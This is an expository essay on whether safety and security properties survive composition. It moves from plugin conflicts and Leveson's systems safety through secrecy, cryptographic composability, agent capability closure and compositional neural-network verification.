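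Kästner and colleagues give the example of two plugins for blogging software. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiley face. The weather tag ends in ":]", so if the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the tag into "[:weather" followed by a smiley face, and the weather plugin finds nothing to replace. Both plugins work if the weather plugin runs first.

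It is hard to say what better specification either author should have written. A plugin that assumes it receives the blogger's original text can't run after another plugin, but if it allows for any earlier changes, its author can't promise anything about what happens to the original text. Someone has to check the plugins in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty plugins form 190 pairs, which an engineer could inspect, but more than a million possible selections.

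The plugins share a piece of text that an engineer can point to, but parts can also affect each other without sharing any data. In a house with a heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window, the three controllers might exchange no messages, yet the fan can push the heater's warm air out of the window. To specify how the heater affects the room's temperature, an engineer would need to know the layout of the house, the physics of moving air and the behaviour of the other two devices. Michael Jackson, a researcher on software requirements, overstates the problem when he says, in a line quoted by Kästner and colleagues, that "the physical world has no compositionality." Masses add up, and one thermometer per room was enough for Simon's building. But Simon's shortcut relied on walls that let little heat through, and an open window lets through much more.

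### System tests, isolation and default rules

Kästner and colleagues expect the divisions of a system into parts to be imperfect, and they recommend preparing for unforeseen interactions. They do not conclude that engineers should stop dividing systems.

Testing the assembled system is the most obvious precaution. A plugin's author can supply a test that should pass whatever else the blogger installs, and the weather plugin's test would fail as soon as someone added the smiley plugin. Learned components can have similar tests, such as one that checks whether a self-driving car detects an obvious traffic light regardless of which other models are running.

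Isolation prevents some interactions altogether. The Android operating system keeps phone apps from reading each other's files and lets them communicate only through channels it controls. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) credits the safety of air traffic control to a similar, deliberate separation. The system's designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next, and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

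Default resolution rules settle conflicts that remain after components have been isolated from one another. In a self-driving car, the cruise control, the map and the emergency braking system may each output a different speed, and the car can always use the lowest. The designers don't need to foresee why the speeds differ. A system can also learn such a rule from data. Kästner and colleagues give the captioning system's reranker as an example, since it could have learned in training to rank sentences that mention people lower if the other two models often get those wrong.

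### Leveson's systems view

Safety engineers reached a similar position long before anyone applied it to learned components. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), nobody on the Atlas and Titan missile programmes of the 1950s was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system, and each engineer answered for the reliability of his own component. The discipline of system safety grew out of defence and space projects like these.

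Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the fullest case for judging the assembled system. Her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes reliability, meaning that a component meets its specification, from safety, the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing toxins. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, she compares firing a gun in an empty desert and in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but far more dangerous in the mall. She also cites guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

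She concludes that engineers can trace a system's hazards down to the behaviour of its components but can't infer that a system is safe because its components are safe in isolation. The book illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, as was common. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse, had no indicator light, and assumed that someone had shut them. A sister ship had once made the crossing safely with its doors open, but the *Herald*'s speed, the shallow water and an undivided car deck also contributed to the accident. Different people had made the decisions behind these factors without knowing how they would combine.

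Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses people want to avoid and works down to the control actions that could cause them. MIT's list of work in this tradition includes a 2025 thesis by Wataru Suzuki on semi-automatic bullet trains in Japan. In one of its scenarios, a train departs while a passenger stands undetected between the train and the platform doors, which can happen without any component failing. The list also includes a 2024 evaluation of STPA for aviation by experts from bodies including the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA. In *Machine Learning in Production* at Carnegie Mellon University, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) teach students to treat models as unreliable components and to apply STPA to systems that contain them.

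### Is AI safety a property of the model?

In March 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this argument to language models in their essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the recipient to a harmful web page. The email might only say that a deadline is near and ask the recipient to click a link. The harmful content is on the page, which the criminal never has to show to the model. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing ordinary emails like this one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail and blocks known harmful addresses.

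The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and it presents its argument as weaker for accidents and for attacks that trick a model with hostile inputs. It also makes exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and says that training models to refuse such requests is important.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is partly a different question, because the best place to intervene need not be the place where safety is defined. But the exceptions suggest a way to reconcile the two titles. A model that never produces an output that is harmful in every context is safe in that respect wherever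 it is installed, but when the harm depends on context, nobody can judge safety from the model alone.

Later proposals mostly combine the levels. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. It proposes verifying users, for instance through their employer, to get the missing context, because users can easily invent context in the request. *Position* (2026) argues for controls on the training data, the model and the surrounding system, because each layer fails in characteristic ways when used alone.

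Jeffrey Snover's blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), which followed a workshop on Leveson's methods, returns to the stricter view that only whole systems, not their components, can be safe or unsafe. In Snover's example, a model that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is harmless however capable it is, but the same model could be very dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in an emergency room without a doctor. Yet the first step in Snover's procedure is to understand the component's flaws, and he admits that models don't come with failure rates like those on a hard disk's specification sheet. An engineer who needs those rates needs facts about the component, even if the component itself can't be called safe or unsafe.

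### The reply from supporters of contracts

Supporters of contracts can accept nearly all of these examples, because the recommended remedies already contain contracts. Android's isolation guarantees that one app can't read another's private files, whatever either app does. The program around Snover's classifier similarly guarantees that it will pass on one of two answers, whatever happens inside the model. These contracts assume nothing about the learned component, so they can be written without a specification of it. They are partial, because they cover only the channels that the enclosure controls. For example, isolating the heater's software from the window's doesn't stop the two devices from interacting through the warm air.

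The lowest-speed rule is also a small composition rule. If the components propose speeds v₁, v₂ and v₃, the car travels at min(v₁, v₂, v₃), so it stays within the safe maximum as long as at least one proposal does. An engineer can prove this without knowing how any of the components works. But the proof only rules out driving too fast, and a car can be unsafe in other ways. If the braking system mistakes a shadow for a wall on a motorway and proposes a speed of zero, the rule makes the car stop, even if a lorry is close behind.

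Leveson's examples can also support the use of contracts. The captain of the *Herald* assumed the doors were shut, but nobody had guaranteed it that day. Engineers moved the Ariane software to a rocket with a different flight path, and a written record of the conditions the software depended on would have given them something to check. Working down from hazards, as Leveson recommends, also produces requirements for individual components. If someone can prove that those requirements together prevent the hazard, they form a set of contracts derived from the whole system rather than from its parts.

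Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, apply this thinking to systems with learned components. They propose a checkpoint at each connection, where software checks the data against a versioned set of constraints and records the result. If a component's outputs vary by chance, the constraints can include statistical properties, such as how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a company changes its approval rules or replaces a model, engineers would recheck only the neighbouring connections. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that the checkpoints can check the declared interface but not all the reasoning that follows. A checkpoint after the captioning system's detector could have rejected malformed lists, but the corrected list for the teddy bear would have passed.

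The objection to relying on system tests is that they cover only the assemblies and conditions that someone tries. A team that tested a thousand selections of the twenty plugins would cover about 0.1% of the possible selections, even ignoring the order in which the plugins run. Leveson agrees that testing has limits. Her column cites an estimate that a single aircraft collision-avoidance system has 10⁴⁰ possible states, and she adds that simulations cover only situations their designers thought of.

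Leveson is just as sceptical of formal verification. She argues in her column that it can show only that two formal models are consistent, and that no complex physical process has a complete mathematical model. She has seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years and found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. The requirements were at fault. Written contracts can expose some missing requirements, but an engineer who never thinks of the lorry behind the car will leave it out of both the contract and the test.

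## Which properties survive composition?

Both camps accept that some properties compose. Masses add up, and so do worst-case times along a chain of steps. The chance that at least one step in a chain fails is at most the sum of the steps' chances of failing. The two camps disagree about how many of the properties people care about have a usable rule of this kind.

*Risks Relating to System Compositions*, a Communications of the ACM column on the gap between theory and practice, warns that policies for security, privacy and safety often contradict each other when engineers combine them, and that combining network protocols often introduces security flaws. It also warns that certifying a system from its components' certificates has hidden problems, and that if a property does not compose, the results of analysing it probably don't either. Decades of research on stability and secrecy show in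 more detail where composition fails and what it takes to repair it.

### Two stable components in a loop

A component is stable if it settles back to rest after a disturbance. Suppose its state is a single number x that follows the rule

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + input.

With no input, the state halves at every step, so a disturbance of 1 shrinks to about 0.001 in ten steps. Now take a second component of the same kind, with state y, and feed each component the other's state times a positive number c:

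x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + c·y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + c·x(t).

Each step multiplies the sum x + y by 0.5 + c and the difference x − y by 0.5 − c. These factors are the eigenvalues of the joint system, which settles only if both lie strictly between −1 and 1. At c = 0.2 they are 0.7 and 0.3, so the system settles. At c = 1 they are 1.5 and −0.5, so the sum grows by half at every step. If both states start at 1, each is about 58 after ten steps.

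Each component is stable alone in both cases, so we can't infer that the pair is stable from the stability of its parts. The instability comes from the feedback loop between x and y. If x feeds y but y does not feed x, then x decays on its own, y eventually receives almost no input, and the pair settles whatever the value of c.

Control engineers get a composition rule by recording each component's gain, which is the most by which it can amplify an input. A steady input of 1 drives the component above towards 2, because 2 = 0.5 × 2 + 1, and no input that stays between −1 and 1 can drive it further from rest than that. Multiplying by c gives each component a gain of 2c. The small-gain condition requires the product of the gains around the loop to be less than 1.

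The proof is short. Let x₀ and y₀ be the sizes of the two starting states, and let X and Y be the largest sizes that x and y reach up to some time. Then

X ≤ x₀ + 2cY and Y ≤ y₀ + 2cX,

and substituting the second inequality into the first gives X ≤ x₀ + 2cy₀ + 4c²X. If 4c² is less than 1, X can never exceed (x₀ + 2cy₀)/(1 − 4c²), however long the system runs. Applying the same argument to later and later stretches of time shows that both states shrink to zero.

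In this example the condition requires c to be below 0.5, which is the exact limit, because 0.5 + c reaches 1 at the same point. In general the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an engineer who relies on it will never accept an unstable loop but will reject some stable ones. Suppose the second component receives −c times x instead of c times x. The gains stay the same, so the condition still requires c to be below 0.5. But the eigenvalues are now 0.5 + ci and 0.5 − ci, where i is the square root of −1. Their size is √(0.25 + c²), which stays below 1 until c reaches about 0.87. The system therefore settles at c = 0.7, but this can't be shown from the gains, which measure how strongly each component responds but not in which direction.

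### Noninterference

Computer security researchers ran into a similar problem with secrecy. They wanted systems that could handle classified and unclassified information together, so they labeled inputs and outputs as high-level (secret) or low-level. They worried especially about Trojan horses, programs that look useful to a high-level user but secretly pass that user's information to a low-level accomplice.

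*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) laid the basis for noninterference, a definition of secrecy. It applies to deterministic systems, whose inputs determine their outputs. Such a system satisfies noninterference if deleting the high-level inputs from any input sequence never changes the low-level outputs.

Many real systems are not deterministic, for instance because several programs take turns in an order nobody controls. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) therefore starts from a more general definition, deducibility security. Under this definition, nothing a low-level user sees can rule out any possible sequence of high-level inputs.

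### Two secure systems that leak together

Daryl McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) is about connecting secure systems. Brackin, McCullough and colleagues give a counterexample with two systems.

System A sends and receives any number of high-level messages. It then sends a low-level "stop" signal and tells low-level users whether the number of high-level messages was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the high-level inputs, because A can also send high-level messages at any time before it stops, and one extra message changes the answer. Either answer is therefore possible whatever the inputs were. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it, and it is also secure alone.

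Now the two systems are connected so that A's stop signal and high-level messages go to B, and B's high-level messages go to A. Both systems count every message that passes between them. If no high-level input arrives from outside, the two counts are equal, so both systems output "odd" or both output "even". A low-level user who sees one "odd" and one "even" can infer that a high-level input has arrived from outside.

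The weakness is in B. A high-level input does not normally affect what B can announce later, because B can send another message to balance it. But if the stop signal arrives immediately after the input, B has no time to do so. A stronger property, restrictiveness, rules this out by requiring that a high-level input followed immediately by a low-level input have the same effect on low-level users as the low-level input alone.

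Two states of a system are equivalent if they differ only in high-level information, and equivalent inputs and outputs are defined in the same way. In a restrictive system, equivalent inputs take equivalent states to equivalent states, and equivalent states produce equivalent outputs. Restrictiveness composes because, if two connected restrictive systems start from equivalent states, the messages they send each other can differ only in high-level content. The receiver of each message therefore also ends up in an equivalent state, and the same argument applies to the next message.

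For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, noninterference and restrictiveness are the same property. But the generalised definition of noninterference, which researchers needed for systems that involve chance or timing, does not compose.

### Why feedback breaks secrecy

In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) worked out which secrecy properties survive which kinds of connection. A trace is the record of one possible run of a system. The table shows whether each property survives when two systems that have it are connected in a chain, where the first feeds the second, or in a feedback loop.

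| Property | Requirement | Chain | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible high-level history can occur with any possible low-level history | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Deleting all high-level inputs and outputs from a possible run leaves a possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised noninterference | Any possible high-level inputs can occur with any possible low-level history | Yes | Not always |
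| Generalised noninference | Deleting all high-level inputs from a possible run leaves a possible run, perhaps with different high-level outputs | Yes | Not always |

All four properties require certain runs to be possible. Separability, for example, requires that if a system can produce two runs, it can also produce a third that combines the high-level part of one with the low-level part of the other. In a chain, the first system's output only has to be something the second can accept, but in a loop, each system's output must also fit what the other sends back at every step. This eliminates many runs, possibly including the required third run. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and gave a way to connect systems that preserves noninterference even with feedback.

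McLean also showed how much information a loop can leak. In a second example of McCullough's, two components process high-level messages and pass them on. When a cancel signal arrives, each component discards any message it is still processing, or, if it has none, reports "nothing to cancel" to low-level users half the time. A component that works fast enough will always have passed its messages on before the signal comes, so alone it leaks nothing. When the two are connected in a loop, however, a message keeps passing between them, and one of them always has it. If a Trojan Horse blocks all messages, both components report "nothing to cancel" a quarter of the time. If it sends one, they never both report this. A low-level accomplice can learn about a sixth of a bit from each signal, so with good coding, the accomplice could steal a 128-bit encryption key using fewer than a thousand signals.

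General composition theories exist for the safety and liveness properties described earlier. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) notes that these properties cover most of what people want a system to do. Safety and liveness do not cover secrecy, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible. For the same reason, replacing a component can destroy secrecy even if the new component does only things the old one was allowed to do. In McLean's example, a system that can produce any output is trivially secure, because nothing a low-level user sees rules out any high-level input. A version that always copies high-level inputs to low-level outputs stays within the permitted behaviour but reveals all those inputs to the low-level user.

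The problem also affects several practical tools, including Jif and SPARK Examiner, which enforce a condition that ignores anything an observer could learn from whether a program gets stuck. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that this condition does not survive fair parallel composition, in which programs run side by side and each gets its turn. Suppose one program prints "a" if a secret bit is 0 and otherwise loops forever, while another prints "b" if the bit is 1 and otherwise loops forever. Each meets the condition, because whenever it prints, it prints the same letter. If the two run side by side, the letter that appears reveals the bit.

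Properties that survive composition tend to exclude useful systems. McLean considers separability close to ideal for nondeterministic systems, but it does not allow low-level events to affect high-level ones, so a separable system could not log low-level activity and send the log out on a high-level channel. Restrictiveness allows such a log, but its definition is more complicated, and it applies only to systems that can accept any input at any time.

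Composition can also help establish secrecy. Mantel points out that a system whose high-level and low-level components have no physical connection satisfies most secrecy properties, even if no one has proved them for the components.

### Universal composability

Cryptographers faced the same question about protocols, the exchanges of messages that let computers agree on a key or hold a sealed-bid auction. Early definitions of security covered a single run of one protocol. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) lists tasks, including encryption, key exchange and commitment, for which these definitions proved too weak when other protocols were running at the same time.

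A commitment protocol works like a sealed envelope. The receiver can't read the value inside until the sender helps open it, and the sender can't change the value in the meantime. An auction needs more than this, because Bob might be able to turn Alice's envelope into one that contains a bid £1 higher without reading hers. Cryptographers added a requirement that nobody can turn one envelope into another with a related value. But Canetti and Fischlin point out in *Universally Composable Commitments* that the standard requirement covers only copies of the same protocol. Even if two different protocols both meet it, an attacker may still be able to turn an envelope made with one into a related envelope made with the other.

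Canetti's definition begins with an ideal version of the task, in which everyone gives their inputs to a trustworthy party who returns the correct outputs. A protocol is secure if attackers can do no more harm to it than to the ideal version. Formally, for every attacker on the real protocol there must be a simulator, an attacker on the ideal version, such that no outside observer can tell the two situations apart. Older definitions had a similar form, but their observer only supplied the inputs at the start and read the outputs at the end. Canetti's observer, called the environment, can exchange information with the attacker at every step, as other protocols on the same network might.

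This change makes a general composition theorem possible. If a large protocol is secure when it uses the ideal version of some task, it remains secure when a protocol that meets Canetti's definition replaces the ideal version, even if any number of other protocols are running at once and an attacker controls their timing. The environment covers every setting in which the protocol might run, as Hedges wanted descriptions of components in general to do.

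Canetti and Fischlin proved that no two-party commitment protocol can satisfy this definition without outside help. The simulator has to work out the value the attacker committed to, so that it can pass that value to the trustworthy party. Older proofs could do this by rewinding the attacker and running it again, but a simulator can't rewind the environment, which stands for the rest of the network. And if the simulator could learn the value with no special advantage, a dishonest receiver could learn it too.

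The task becomes possible if everyone shares a string of data drawn in advance from an agreed distribution. In the proof, the simulator chooses the string and hides a trapdoor in it that opens the envelopes. Whoever generates the real string could do the same, so the users have to trust them. Canetti and Fischlin's other solution is to use additional servers, most of which must be honest.

### Spera's theorem on joint capabilities

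*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the question to AI agents. It describes an agent by a set of capabilities, such as searching a database or booking a flight, and rules stating that certain capabilities together provide another. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains every capability an agent can reach from A by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

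The main theorem needs only one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together provide a forbidden capability f. Then cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so both sets are safe, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. For example, one agent in an accounts department might be able to register new suppliers and another to approve payments. Together they can pay a fake supplier, which neither can do alone.

Spera argues that this failure cannot arise if every rule has a single prerequisite. That is true when agents pool their capabilities under a fixed set of rules, because anything the pair can reach is already reachable by one of them alone, but it is not true of composition in general. In the earlier reachability example, the confidential database leaked through one-to-one links alone because each part brought its own links. The paper's title is also broader than its theorem, which shows that one kind of safety can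 fail to survive combination but does not establish how many other kinds survive.

Spera examined 900 trajectories, or records of multi-step tasks, from two public benchmarks for AI systems that use tools to see how common joint dependencies are. At least one step needed several capabilities together in 42.6% of the trajectories (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). An automated rule identified many of the dependencies, and two planned replications on other benchmarks were still pending. More importantly, the figure counts joint dependencies of any kind, most of which may be harmless. In Spera's example, a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. Spera acknowledges that the results do not show that any safety incident occurred, but they suggest that an auditor who considers capabilities one at a time would misdescribe many ordinary tasks.

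Spera acknowledges that the mathematics was already known and that security researchers have spent decades studying attacks that combine permissions. Spera presents the application to AI agents as the new contribution. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so there is a commercial interest in the conclusion that checking agents separately is not enough.

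The paper also offers a way to restore the guarantee. Each agent supplies its full list of capabilities instead of a verdict that it is safe. Software then merges the lists, computes the closure and checks it for anything forbidden. The time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the rule set, and the answer is always right if the rules are complete. Making them complete is difficult because someone has to foresee every harmful combination of capabilities. Without the rule about suppliers and payments, for example, the software would approve the combination of the two accounting agents.

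*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that the safety of a group of language models depends mainly on the pattern of connections between them. It reports that a group's answers can vary dramatically with the order in which the models contribute, and that early judgements spread whether or not they are correct. The two-component loop supports only part of this argument. Cutting one connection made the pair stable for every c, so the pattern matters, but with both connections in place, stability depended on the components' gains.

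### The price of a composition rule

Researchers have usually found composition rules by requiring more of the parts. They require either a richer interface, such as a gain or a list of capabilities instead of a verdict, or a stronger property, such as restrictiveness or universal composability. Both approaches make the rules less general. The small-gain condition rejects some loops that would have settled, separability rules out ordinary audit logs, and two people can't use a universally composable commitment protocol without outside help.

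Another option is to guarantee fewer properties of the whole. Kruse and Patrignani's *Composing Secure Compilers* studies compilers, which translate programs from one language into another, usually in many separate passes. A secure compiler preserves certain properties of a program even when the compiled program runs alongside hostile code. If one pass preserves the properties in a set C₁ and the next preserves those in C₂, together they are guaranteed to preserve only the properties in both sets, C₁ ∩ C₂. The rule extends to any number of passes, and each additional pass can remove properties from this set but never add any. If the passes all work within a single language, engineers can also reorder them without losing the guarantee.

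Some compiler passes do not preserve the property people want. Kruse and Patrignani give the example of a short function that loops forever if it receives an invalid memory address and otherwise reads from that address. A widely used compiler removes the loop when set to make programs faster, so an attacker can make the compiled function read from an invalid address. Engineers can add a pass that inserts safety checks. The finished program has this protection if the checks go in after the unsafe pass, but if they go in earlier, the unsafe pass may remove them along with the loop.

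## Can contracts be found and checked for neural networks?

A composition rule needs a proved fact about each component. Kästner and colleagues doubted that anyone could prove such facts about learned components, because nobody can specify, for example, what makes a caption good. Researchers who verify neural networks settle for narrower properties that they can state exactly, such as a limit on how far a controller may turn the wheel.

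Researchers divide systems in two ways. Some split a single network into groups of layers, because the calculations for the whole network don't fit in memory. The conditions that connect the groups concern internal numbers with no agreed meaning, so software has to find these conditions. Others keep the network whole and treat it as one component of a machine, such as a car or a drug pump. The condition that connects the network to the rest of the machine concerns positions, speeds or doses, and engineers can work it out from what the machine must never do.

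### What a verifier proves about a network

The most common property in this field is local robustness. Suppose a network N classifies a picture x as a stop sign. It is locally robust at x if

N(x + p) = N(x) for every p whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.

With ε = 1/255, no change of at most one brightness level per pixel can alter the answer. This is a contract that assumes the input lies within ε of this picture and guarantees that the answer stays the same. Stating it doesn't require a definition of a stop sign. But it covers only inputs close to one picture, and it can hold even if the network's answer is wrong. Duong, Le and colleagues, in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, add that it does not capture coordinated changes to many pixels, such as those a filter makes.

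A verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements, and the leading ones calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1), where x₁ lies between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Then 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 lies between −4 and 6, so y lies between 0 and 6. The verifier uses this range to calculate bounds for the next layer, and continues until it reaches the output. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the property holds for every permitted input.

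Simple ranges ignore how neurons vary together. If two neurons both output x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the two ranges alone would allow anything from −2 to 2. Verifiers reduce this error by tracking linear relationships between neurons. When the bounds are still too loose, verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each case separately. Both methods take memory, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

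### Cutting a network into pieces

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies the sequential assume-guarantee rule to the layers of a network. The paper's program, CoVeNN, cuts the network into consecutive pieces, proves bounds on each piece's outputs, and assumes those bounds when verifying the next piece. It runs an existing verifier on one piece at a time, so the calculation for the whole network never has to fit in the graphics card's memory. Where possible, CoVeNN cuts between layers at places where few numbers pass from one piece to the next, and it makes the pieces as large as the verifier can handle.

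CoVeNN's worked example is a small network with inputs x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The goal is to prove that the output y₁ is always greater than the output y₂. CoVeNN cuts the network into a front half and a back half at a layer with two neurons, n₁ and n₂.

A quick pass through the front half proves that n₁ lies in [−5, 5] and n₂ in [−10, 10]. These bounds are correct but too loose for the verifier to show that y₁ is greater than y₂ for every pair of values they allow.

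To find tighter bounds, CoVeNN then searches for inputs that make each neuron's value as high or as low as possible. The values it finds span [−2, 2] and [−4, 4]. The search can miss extreme cases, so the true ranges may be wider. CoVeNN therefore guesses [−3, 3] and [−5, 5], which lie between these ranges and the earlier, looser bounds.

The verifier can't prove this guess either, but its failed attempt gives weaker limits that it can prove. For instance, it can't prove that n₁ ≥ −3, but it can prove that n₁ + 3 ≥ −1, which means that n₁ ≥ −4. Correcting all the limits in this way gives [−4, 4] and [−7, 7]. These are tight enough for the verifier to show that the back half always makes y₁ greater than y₂. Together, the proved limits and this result prove the property for the whole network.

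The later attempt gives tighter bounds than the quick pass because the verifier analyzes only the neurons with the widest ranges, and does so more thoroughly. If the bounds are still too loose, CoVeNN repeats the process. As long as its verifier is correct, CoVeNN never proves a false property, because the bounds include every value that can occur. It may fail to prove a true property, because the bounds also include combinations of values for n₁ and n₂ that never occur together.

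### How much CoVeNN gained

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven image networks, with 20 properties for each. Four were classifiers of a standard type called ResNet, and their properties concerned local robustness. The other three were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and their properties limited how far the reconstruction could deviate when the input changed slightly. The table shows how many properties the verifier NeuralSAT proved alone, and how many CoVeNN proved when it used NeuralSAT on the pieces.

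| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without tightening | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total of 140 | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

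A second whole-network verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 11. Both verifiers ran out of memory or time on five of the seven networks. On the smallest ResNet, which NeuralSAT could handle whole, CoVeNN proved no more than NeuralSAT. The largest ResNet has 110 layers and about 0.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). CoVeNN cut it into three pieces, and tightening the bounds made no further difference. For the autoencoders, tightening the bounds produced nearly all the gain.

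The comparison depends on the equipment and on tuning. The graphics card had 24 gigabytes of memory, and one with more memory would let the whole-network verifiers go further. Duong and colleagues did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would, and it supports one of the autoencoders' layer types poorly. No verifier in the study settled 42 of the 140 properties, so nobody knows how many of those are true.

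CoVeNN partly answers the objection that learned components have no specifications, because it generates the internal ones automatically. But someone still has to specify the property of the whole network, and the internal contracts are made for a single proof. For example, CoVeNN chose the bounds [−4, 4] and [−7, 7] to prove one property, and they hold for one front half and one range of inputs. If a developer retrains the network, CoVeNN has to start again. Engineers therefore get the memory savings expected from composition, but little of the freedom to replace or reuse parts. Whether trained networks contain parts with stable functions of their own is a separate question.

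### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP shows more broadly what verifiers can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple verifier, entered as a baseline, settled 1,551.

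One of the oldest sets of problems, about networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, shows how fast progress has been. These networks have only 300 neurons each, but some of the original proofs took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each problem.

People submit problems that are within verifiers' reach or just beyond it, so the 94% success rate doesn't measure what share of an engineer's questions verifiers could settle. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but the competition included only 18 problems about it, some of which allow changes to just one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. One set of problems covers two transformers that classify small pictures and have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and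 narrow so that verifiers could handle them, and the transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

Networks trained to meet stronger contracts also tend to be less accurate. In another set of problems, the designer trained classifiers of small pictures specifically to be robust. A wide network trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel classified 85% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 60%. The same kind of network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 58% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35%.

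Some entries present a modular system to the verifier as a single function. In a learned database index, one network's prediction determines which of several others runs next. Verifiers couldn't readily handle this switch, so the designers of the problem trained one larger network to replace them all. Other designers build a machine's physics or a power grid's constraints into the network. The competition's new specification language, introduced in 2026, can describe properties that involve several networks, which should make such workarounds less necessary.

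Verifiers can also be wrong, which matters for CoVeNN because its guarantee depends on a correct verifier. The organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers model the network using exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

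Such proofs would be especially useful now that AI can write the verifiers. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it settled 3,108 problems. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it, but a competition can reveal only the errors that its problems trigger.

### A network that steers a car

The designer of a machine usually needs to know how the whole machine behaves, for example whether a car stays on the road, rather than whether its network is locally robust. Staying on the road depends on the network, the other software and the physics together.

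Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, separate these with a composition rule. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W a model of the physical world, and Φ the property that the whole system must have. The designer looks for a condition ψ on the network such that

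ψ(N) holds, and for every function f, if ψ(f) holds then Φ(W(S(f))) holds.

Together, these statements imply Φ(W(S(N))). A verifier can check ψ(N) without using any facts about cars. An interactive theorem prover, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step, can help prove the rest without using any facts about the inside of the network. Because the second statement covers every f, the designer can replace the network with any other that satisfies ψ and keep the rest of the proof, which CoVeNN's internal contracts do not allow.

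Their first example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At every step, the network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and changes the car's sideways velocity. The theorem assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 per step and that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. The condition ψ is that if both readings are within 3.25 of the centre, the network's correction is less than 1.25 away from

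(previous reading) − 2 × (current reading).

If the sensor were perfect and the network hit this target exactly, the correction would cancel the car's present motion, and its next position would equal the latest change in the wind. Imperfections add to this. Putting ψ into the equations of motion gives

next position = (change in wind) + (effect of sensor errors) + (network's deviation from the target).

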